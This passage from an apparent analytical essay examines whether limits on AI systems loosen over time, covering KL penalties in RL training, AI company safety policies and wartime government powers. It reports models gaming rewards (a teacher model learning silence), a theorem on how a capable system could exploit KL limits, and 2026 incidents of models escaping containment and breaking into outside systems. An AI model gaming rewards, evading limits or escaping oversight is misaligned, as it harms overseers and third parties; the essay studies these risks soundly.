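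- after round i, original × exp(i × reward / β).

The last expression is also the ideal solution for a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. If β is 0.1, the fifth round has the same ideal solution as a single round with a penalty of 0.02, even though the stated β is still 0.1.

Suppose the original model gives a certain flawed answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.1 higher than all the others, which score the same. With β at 0.1, someone monitoring the training would see the following results.

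| Round | Equivalent β without resets | Chance of the flawed answer | Nats from the current reference | Nats from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

The model ends up giving the flawed answer most of the time, yet its KL divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.12 nats. Its divergence from the original model is about 17 times larger, but developers would see this only if they kept the original and continued to measure against it.

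The formula describes where each round would end if training ran to completion, but real training often stops well before that. With β at 0.0001, the formula implies that a difference of 0.1 in reward would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. No training run gets anywhere near this, so NVIDIA's penalty probably affected the pace and stability of training much more than its end point.

Some developers move the reference for that purpose. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to give shorter answers, but worried that a model might learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They added a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which they regularly updated to the current model. This prevents any single large jump but not a long series of small ones.

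A moving reference has problems even as a way to slow changes in the model. *ARMOR* (2026) set the reference to the best version of the model so far and found that the KL penalty kept training stable only when it was so strict that the model could hardly improve.

The effect would be more severe for an enforcer with a quantile threshold. Suppose the written rules keep q at 0.1, but each year the operators replace the base distribution with the enforcer's own recent behavior, perhaps because they have come to trust it. In the second year, the enforcer picks from the top 10% of the top 10%, or the top 1% of what the investigator might do. In the third year, it picks from the top 0.1%. With the earlier base risk of 0.001, the bound on the probability of serious harm rises from 0.01 in the first year to 0.1 in the second and 1 in the third, which guarantees nothing. The one-way rule took seven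 breaches to reach that point.

### Resets compared with a falling β

If resetting the reference only has the same effect as lowering β, then lowering β directly should work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts. They treated a large reward model as the truth and used its judgments to train a smaller one, the proxy. They then trained language models on the proxy and used the large reward model to compare their summaries with existing ones. In the main experiments, they reset the reference every 200 steps.

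| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did much better in three of the four cases. For the smallest Pythia model, the researchers also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same ideal solution by the fifth round. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy scores, as expected from the formula, but the run with resets had a considerably higher true score. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i, so that the ideal solution matched that of resets in every round. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

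Their explanation is that the path training takes matters, as well as where the model ends up. If training continues after the reward has leveled off, the model tends to settle in a region where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, and in these experiments the proxy was more accurate there. A reset then keeps the model close to that region during the next round, whereas lowering β would not.

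The advantage was less consistent in a second set of experiments, in which models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano compared their answers with reference answers. The win rates were 16.9% with a fixed reference model and 17.4% with resets for one model size, 27.6% and 27.1% for another, and 52.8% and 49.2% for the third. Resets also needed many more training steps.

Ackermann and colleagues recommend dropping the KL penalty and instead directly discouraging solutions where the score is very sensitive to small changes in the model. This method did better than both in these tests, with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. They warn that it could fail if the proxy is wrong across a whole region where the score hardly changes.

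Moving the reference can therefore be a good engineering decision. In the summarizing task, however, the proxy scores at step 1,200 were so similar that the researchers could judge the decision only by using a separate measure of the truth.

### A limit that can fail without being loosened

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit may be weak from the start, even if nobody changes it. The limit keeps a system close to a base model, which only predicts how trusted people behave, so the system can stay within the limit and still behave differently from those people.

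Suppose investigators would never forge a document, but the base model, which can't rule forgery out, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that copies the base model exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the investigators, because it sometimes forges a document and they never do.

The paper's main theorem shows how a capable system could exploit this uncertainty. It treats the base model as an ideal predictor that considers every possible account of how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each account has a variant in which people behave the same way until some new event, such as the first shipment by drone, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, the evidence fits both versions equally well, so the predictor can't rule out the variant and can only give it less weight for being more complicated.

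If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, it has at least about one-millionth of the original account's weight. A system could then follow it using at most about 13.9 nats of KL divergence in total, however long it went on maximizing reward. If an enforcer were allowed 2.30 nats per decision and could carry over what it didn't use, seven decisions would be enough.

More data about people barely strengthens the limit. It does so only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly.

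The researchers also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty. So they used a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation instead.

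The teacher learned to say nothing, which tended to make the student silent too. The scoring system rated an empty reply as neutral, so silence earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its KL budget at the start to establish the silence and almost none to maintain it. When another AI model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

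A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence, so the trained model had probably moved further from real people than from the base model.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a system can concentrate its KL divergence in one decisive change, so a limit that looks strict when averaged over many actions may be loose in practice. It does not show that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. Also, Mixtral is not an ideal predictor, and the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

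Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any account of human behavior that remains plausible. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the system stops to ask a person for help. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, an action that the trusted people would never take gets a probability of zero, and a KL limit then rules it out. The method is too demanding to compute exactly, and approximating it was an open problem when they wrote.

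No direct follow-up appears to have been published since then, but *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about ordinary training. It studies models rewarded when their answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. A typical KL penalty adds up the changes across every word, so the way to earn this reward with the smallest penalty is to change only the few words of the final answer and leave the reasoning alone. The answers can then collapse to a single response while the total divergence stays small.

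### Practice in late 2026

Developers still disagree about the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) reports that a fixed reference is common where a reward model might be over-optimized. It also lists successful reasoning systems with no KL penalty and several methods that update the reference during training, including one that uses a running average of the model's recent versions.

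Ackermann and colleagues report that, among large models with published training methods, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the KL penalty and Kimi K2 was trained with it. All three models date from 2025 and are weak evidence of what the leading companies do now.

Some researchers are trying to make a fixed reference model less restrictive. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the model being trained with the reference only on correct answers. Training then penalizes the model for losing correct solutions it used to find, but not for abandoning its old mistakes.

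These developers loosened the limit to improve performance, not in response to an enforcement failure. NVIDIA's resets come closest to the enforcer's situation because falling scores prompted some of them, but a bad test result puts far less pressure on a team than a breach with victims and a public inquiry would.

Restoring the limit is also much easier in training. Developers choose β again for every run, can keep the original model, and can discard a run that goes wrong. If an enforcer ran continuously, nothing would routinely require its operators to choose the limit again, and they couldn't undo the harm it had caused.

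## Safety rules at AI companies after competition and after incidents

Companies that train language models also publish rules about when they will hold a model back. These rules resemble an enforcer's limit more closely than a KL penalty does, because they stay in force from one model to the next until the company changes them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their rules, or allowed themselves to, because of competitors. OpenAI also tightened its rules sharply in 2026, after its models broke into other organizations' systems.

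### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards a model with those abilities needs. A model at the "High" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

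OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how the company could loosen these requirements. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

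OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change publicly makes it harder to loosen its rules quietly. But the conditions apply only to the decision to loosen, and the announcement doesn't cover what happens if the rival later adds safeguards or withdraws its system. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival makes OpenAI's minimum depend on what a less careful company does. The condition about overall risk may become easier to meet as things get worse, because a second dangerous system adds less to the total risk when one is already on the market.

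Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rival clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the framework and planned to address it through rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause since then. The clause may not last in its present form, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

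### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The early versions were mainly if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people build biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

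Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, ends with a log of changes since 2023. These are the main ones, with the company's reasons for loosening the policy.

| Version | Loosened | Strengthened | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three; the ability to copy itself and survive online no longer triggers stricter protections automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new reports on abilities and safeguards | Frequent tests crowded out better ones; the old trigger was too cautious |
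| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programs | Abilities don't come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | None | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review | One company can't solve the problem alone |
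| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | Some of the information is very sensitive, and the company is growing |

Anthropic lengthened the gap between evaluations after missing a deadline. In its public record of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. It justified the longer gap on the grounds that the delay had produced better tests. The delay may have improved the tests, but this is still a small example of a company breaking its own limit and then loosening it.

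Version 3.0 made a much bigger change by dropping Anthropic's implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so it made the change before competition had forced it to choose.

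Anthropic's exception for competitors had been growing for years. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces it back to the first version of the policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong protections that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

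Anthropic removed one of its safety thresholds for AI research just as it was starting to matter. Under version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic would have required a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that greatly speeds up progress in the whole field. Version 3.4 narrowed the remaining threshold, so that a model does not cross it if AI tools do most of the work but overall progress stays steady.

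Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each new leading model, and its regular risk reports now cover similar topics. But these reports only inform the public about a risk, while the old rule required Anthropic to reduce it. Over the nine versions, Anthropic has mostly expanded its duties to disclose and cut back the duties that could stop or delay a model.

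### Whether anything came back

The log up to July 2026 records no case in which Anthropic restored a weakened commitment to its earlier form. Version 3.1 comes closest by stating that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but that is much weaker than a commitment to pause. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. This new check doesn't replace the one Anthropic removed.

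Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 lowered none of the protections already in use and weakened only Anthropic's plans for more capable models. Anthropic now commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic has also written down conditions under which stronger limits would return. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay its own work until its protections match theirs. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent promises. The weakness of Anthropic's promises is that the looser rule applies whenever the evidence is missing, which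 Anthropic expects to happen often.

It is too soon to call version 3.0 a ratchet under the earlier test. Anthropic loosened the policy because rivals might not hold back, and that reason still applies. It will be easier to judge if the other leading companies adopt strong protections and Anthropic has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had already tightened one limit before its best-known incident of 2026 became public. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' limited use of a model designed for very long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI suspended access. It then wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

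In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment with no authorized internet connection. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately suspended the research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then decided case by case which could restart.

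OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also required stronger isolation and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

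The incident was only one of the reasons. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra had played no part in the break-in. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development for models at that level, so a rule OpenAI had written in advance called for a tighter limit based on what a model might be able to do, before the model had caused any harm.

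A second failure followed on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had found a gap in the network controls of a restricted training environment. The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. After this second failure, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

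During that pause OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

The pauses ended, but many of the controls remained. OpenAI described them on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports on. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation that its other models continually try to break through. It monitors everything the models in training produce during research. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' code has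 no way to stop it. A model must also pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and another before public release.

These controls have no end date, but OpenAI can still change them, and a few weeks is too short to show whether they will last. The monitoring uses computing power every day, so a long period without incidents could create pressure to cut it back.

### How the direction of pressure depends on who caused the failure

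In all three of OpenAI's incidents, an AI system did something its operators didn't want, and the company responded by restricting AI systems, which makes sense because the system's freedom to act was part of the cause. When an AI enforcer fails to stop a smuggler, the smuggler causes the harm and the enforcer's limit looks like the obstacle, so the same kind of public alarm can lead to loosening the limit.

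Company safety rules and an enforcer's limits also differ in periods without incidents. A company is under constant pressure to loosen its safety rules, because they take time and computing power and may help its competitors. Anthropic's log lists no incident as the reason for any loosening. An incident can lead a company to tighten its rules again, but there might be no similar event that leads anyone to tighten an enforcer's limit.

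OpenAI's monitoring system, which uses AI to detect violations by other AI systems, is the nearest real example of an enforcer after a breach. Before the July break-in, it did not cover all the research runs that used tools. Afterwards, OpenAI extended its coverage and had it pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more and more computing power. In August, the most serious alerts went to people, who decided whether to pause the activity. By November, the system automatically stopped a job if it detected that a model had reached the internet.

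The July incident led to tighter limits on the models that broke out and more power for the systems that monitor them. The enforcer argument predicts the second change. The added power was probably justified in this case, because wrongly stopping a training job wastes time and money but can't do much worse. It would be harder to justify for an enforcer that could cut off a hospital's supplier, where a mistake could do more harm.

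Defense against outside hackers is a weaker example of a threat from other people giving a reason to loosen a limit, as it would for an enforcer. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues for wider access to powerful defensive tools because advanced hacking abilities are likely to spread to other developers and attackers. It already gives vetted defenders access to abilities that it withholds from the public. But OpenAI describes the vetting as a way to keep these abilities from attackers, and the plan responds to a general threat rather than a particular failure.

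Outside threats can loosen the limits on an AI system, but misuse of a company's own model can tighten them. If a user tricks Claude into helping with a weapon, the user causes the harm, but Claude is the tool. Anthropic has responded by building filters that block harmful requests and answers. Whether limits loosen or tighten depends on whether people see the AI system as the source of the harm or as the means of preventing it. An enforcer could be both, for example if it missed a shipment and wrongly closed a pharmacy in the same week, and the record of these two companies doesn't show which failure would affect its limits more.

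### Recalibration or broken promises

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, defends the changes as a response to experience with a policy it had always planned to revise. It says that its thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than expected, that government action was slow, and that some of the protections planned for later models may be impossible for one company to implement. On the last point, it cites a RAND report that found the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have redefined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

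Williams and Freund mostly accept this defense, although their first reaction was negative. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Keeping the old exception for competitors would also have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. The company can still make that argument, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

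The critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment to pause was binding. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding the same transparency.

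Some of Anthropic's revisions look like recalibration. In 2024 the company concluded that the level of self-copying ability it had first chosen as the trigger for stricter protections didn't justify them. That is a judgment about the danger, which later evidence could confirm or refute. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because of new evidence about politics, competitors and the difficulty of the task, not because it had found that its models were safer than it had thought. When it announced that decision, it wrote that it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risks from its models were low.

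Anthropic's best answer is that the old policy measured the wrong risk, because the world faces the combined risk from all developers and a pause by one of them might increase it. This could be correct, but it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, which the company has a strong commercial interest in believing. The same argument also gives every other leading developer a reason not to pause.

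A shared limit would weaken the competitive reason for loosening safety rules. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement looked difficult. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI proposed common thresholds that no developer would pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate, but left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would prove it was ready to pass it.

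## Taxes and controls that outlasted the world wars

Governments at war face much the same pressure as an enforcer's operators would after a breach. An outside enemy causes the harm, and the usual limits on state power look like obstacles to stopping it. Britain and the United States greatly loosened those limits in both world wars, and economists and lawyers have argued for more than sixty years about how much of the new power the two governments later gave up.

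### Steps in British public spending

The earliest statistical account is Peacock and Wiseman's *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They calculated that British public spending rose from 9% of national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. Spending peaked in years of war or preparation for war, and after each world war it settled on a higher plateau than before.

Peacock and Wiseman explain this with three assumptions: governments like to spend more, citizens dislike paying more tax, and governments have to pay some attention to citizens. In settled times people have a fairly fixed idea of a tolerable tax rate, which holds spending down even if they would like better services. A war raises the rate they will tolerate. By the time it ends they are used to paying more, and Peacock and Wiseman remark that it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it there".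 The government can then afford programs it wanted before the war but hadn't dared to fund. Peacock and Wiseman call this the displacement effect.

They also describe an inspection effect, in which a war draws attention to problems people had overlooked. In the Second World War, bombing forced the government to take over hospital services that charities had provided, and the public wanted a state health service to continue afterwards. Such a lasting change may be a recalibration, because people had learned something about the old arrangements.

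The steps remain visible after allowing for inflation and population growth, and after removing war pensions, interest on war debt and even peacetime defense spending. Unemployment pushed spending up in the 1930s, but only for a time. Still, two large wars in one country are not much evidence. Support for welfare spending had been growing since at least 1906, and the vote was spreading to the people who stood to gain most from that spending. Peacock and Wiseman don't claim that every upheaval leaves spending permanently higher.

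### Higgs's five stages

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, extended the argument from spending to government power in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divides an emergency into five stages:

1. normality before the crisis;
2. expansion, as the government takes on new powers;
3. maturity, when those powers are at their peak;
4. retrenchment, when it gives some of them up;
5. normality after the crisis, with a larger government than there would have been without it.

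The last stage makes this a ratchet. It is also the hardest to verify, because that requires comparing the actual government with a hypothetical one.

Higgs gives several reasons why governments don't fully give up the powers they gain in a crisis. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) emphasizes people inside and outside government who use a crisis to get what they already wanted. Some emergency agencies continue, and their staff and clients would lose if they closed. Some emergency laws stay in force, and court rulings made under pressure become precedents for normal times. Higgs gives most weight to a change in beliefs, because people who have lived with a government power come to see it as normal.

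The American draft shows how a precedent can outlast the measure that set it. After entering the First World War, the United States drafted more than 2.8 million men, 72% of those who joined the armed forces from then on (Higgs, 2013, *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century*). The draft ended with the war, but the Supreme Court had upheld it in 1918, and Congress started a new one in 1940, more than a year before the country was at war again.

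Higgs makes a bolder claim about the years between the wars in an essay published by FEE, an American free-market foundation. He notes that by 1939 federal spending had reached 10% of national product and federal regulation covered farming and labor relations. He attributes this mainly to the First World War and to Franklin Roosevelt's program against the Depression, the New Deal, which he treats as a product of the war. He has a point, since the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to struggling banks from 1932, closely followed the model of a wartime lender. But an economic collapse on that scale would surely have produced demands for federal action even without a wartime precedent.

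### What stayed and what went

Individual measures had very different fates.

| Measure | Wartime change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US income-tax withholding | Began for most wages in July 1943 | Still in force |
| Top US income-tax rate | From 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918; 94% in 1944 | Down to 25% by 1925; at least 70% until 1980 |
| US excess-profits tax | Introduced in 1917 and again in 1940 | Ended after 1921 and again after 1945 |
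| British pub hours | Cut to about five and a half a day in most areas from 1915 | Partly restored in 1921; compulsory weekday afternoon closing until 1988 |
| British food rationing | Began in January 1940 | Ended in July 1954 |
| British identity cards | Introduced in September 1939 | Abolished in February 1952 |
| US price controls | General controls from 1942 | Most ended by November 1946 |
| US wartime censorship | Began in December 1941 | Ended in August 1945 |

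Income tax withholding is a clear case of a wartime measure that stayed. Before 1943, Americans generally paid income tax in the year after they earned the money. This was manageable with about 4 million taxpayers in 1939, but the number was growing quickly and reached about 43 million by 1945, so Congress required employers to deduct the tax from wages. Milton Friedman, who worked on the plan at the Treasury, later became a leading critic of big government and wished he could abolish withholding, though he still thought the war had required it.

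Withholding looks like a ratchet by the test used for the enforcer, because it remained after the need for war revenue passed. It could also reasonably be called a recalibration, since a government that taxes most workers needs a practical way to collect the money, and many workers find a regular deduction easier than an annual bill. The mass income tax and withholding both lasted, and each gave the government a reason to keep the other.

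The tax system built for the Second World War outlasted it, but an economist looking only at federal spending in 1948 could reasonably have concluded that the war had left little behind. Spending had exceeded 40% of national product in 1944 and was back to about 11% in 1948, only slightly above Higgs's figure for 1939. When the Korean War pushed spending up to about 20%, the tax system was already in place to pay for it. Spending has stayed above 15% ever since.

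British pub hours were only partly restored after the First World War. Before the war, a London pub could open from five in the morning until half past midnight. The wartime government cut the hours drastically, largely because it thought drinking was slowing munitions work. That reason ended in 1918, and in 1921 Parliament allowed eight hours a day, or nine in London, but kept a compulsory afternoon break.

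By then Parliament had some new evidence, because convictions for drunkenness in England and Wales had fallen from about 189,000 in 1913 to about 29,000 in 1918. Shorter hours don't explain the whole drop, since millions of men were away and beer had become weaker and more expensive. Even so, the 1921 law was a new decision made for a peacetime reason, and it relaxed some of the wartime restrictions. It is harder to defend keeping the afternoon break in England and Wales until 1988, long after the wartime concern about shell production had ended.

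Rationing is weak evidence of a ratchet, even though it lasted nine years after the war in Europe, because the original reason for it had not passed. Britain was still short of food and of the dollars to buy it with, and the government even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the fighting. Rationing was also unpopular, and the Conservatives, who campaigned against controls, removed the last of it in 1954.

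Identity cards were harder to justify. The government had introduced them to help with conscription and rationing, but after the war the police routinely asked to see them. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The High Court upheld his conviction the following year, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the use of a wartime law for a purpose Parliament had not intended. The case helped prompt the government to abolish the cards a few months later, twelve years after introducing them.

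American price controls ended faster. Congress let them lapse in the summer of 1946 and then revived them in a weaker form, but President Truman abandoned most of them by November, after ranchers had held back their cattle and meat had disappeared from the shops. Rent control lasted longer, and a small number of New York apartments are still under rules that descend from it. The idea of controls was already familiar by 1971, when President Nixon froze wages and prices across the economy without a world war to justify it.

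The Office of Censorship fits poorly with Higgs's argument about agencies. It employed more than 10,000 people to examine mail and cables and to advise newspapers on what to leave out, yet it stopped censoring as soon as Japan surrendered and closed within three months. Its staff's interest in keeping their jobs was evidently not enough to save it.

Most of the measures that ended had burdened people daily, and those people knew the cause. Shoppers blamed rationing, landlords and ranchers blamed price control, and editors wanted to print news that censorship kept out. Withholding income tax from paychecks made the tax less noticeable. The comparison is only suggestive, because critics and defenders of government could each pick wartime measures that support their view.

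### Statistical tests

Longer data series give the ratchet some support, mostly from the first half of the twentieth century. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) examined Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and Britain from 1830 to 2006. Its simplest test was whether sharp rises in government spending as a share of the economy were followed by falls of a similar size. In both countries the share stayed up after the First World War. After the Second World War, the British figures show a lasting shift only if one ignores the upward trend already under way.

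The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, uses Sweden as a counterexample to Higgs because it avoided both wars, had a fairly mild depression, and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. This is a good objection to the claim that crises explain most of the growth of government. But Durevall and Henrekson's figures show a lasting step up in Swedish spending during the First World War, so the war affected Sweden even though it didn't fight.

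Durevall and Henrekson also tested a broader version of the theory, in which recessions raise the spending share by more than recoveries lower it. Between the wars, this difference was statistically significant in Britain, while in Sweden it was large but not statistically significant. Britain after 1948 also shows an asymmetry, which accounts for about 70% of the growth in the spending share up to 1984. But it comes from spending rising quickly in good times, the opposite of what a theory about crises predicts. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Changes in the proportion of children and old people explain much of the change in spending in recent decades.

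The same division between periods appears in a larger sample. In *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure*, Gallegati and Tamberi (2022) used data on 17 developed countries from 1880 to 2018 and found three waves of rapid growth in spending, one around each world war and a third from the 1960s. A ratchet helps to explain the period before the Second World War, but they explain the later decades by changing ideas about whether markets or governments were more likely to fail.

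Studies of economic crises since the 1960s disagree about whether the effects on government last. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004) found that in wealthy countries between 1975 and 1998, government spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and only partly came down in expansions, adding about 2% of GDP in the long run. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and looked for effects five and ten years after a crisis. Most were statistically insignificant, and crises involving inflation or the currency were followed by less regulation. The only lasting effect they reported was that countries with more years of crisis ended up with weaker legal systems and property rights.

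*And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017) covers 68 countries over nearly the same years, and its findings are closer to Higgs's. Governments, especially left-wing ones, expanded spending and regulation after crises, and right-wing governments tended not to reverse the increases when they next took office. Unlike the earlier study, this one separates governments by ideology, whereas an average across all of them could hide opposite responses. However, it also found that governments could cut back during long periods of growth.

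Higgs's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, published by the Independent Institute, offers a reply to most of these results. Higgs objects that economists treat his thesis as a claim about spending, when he had always included the scope and power of government, which are harder to measure. Censors, draft boards and identity cards cost little compared with an army. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) supports his point. It examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

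Government power is hard to measure. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, cite the growth of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to about 90,000 in 2024. Page count is a crude measure because repeals add pages too. Federal employment grew from 1.9 million to 3 million over the same period, more slowly than the population.

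During the COVID-19 emergency, US federal spending rose from about 21% of GDP in 2019 to about 31% in 2020. By 2024 it had fallen to about 23%, and higher interest payments made up roughly half of the remaining gap. England had dropped nearly all of its legal restrictions on daily life by the end of February 2022. Some of the rules that lasted gave people more freedom. A quick license for putting café tables on English pavements became permanent in 2024, and Congress kept extending coverage of video appointments under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. These are only examples, but they fit Young and Bologna's finding that a crisis can reduce regulation as well as increase it.

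### Whether the ratchet has a mechanism

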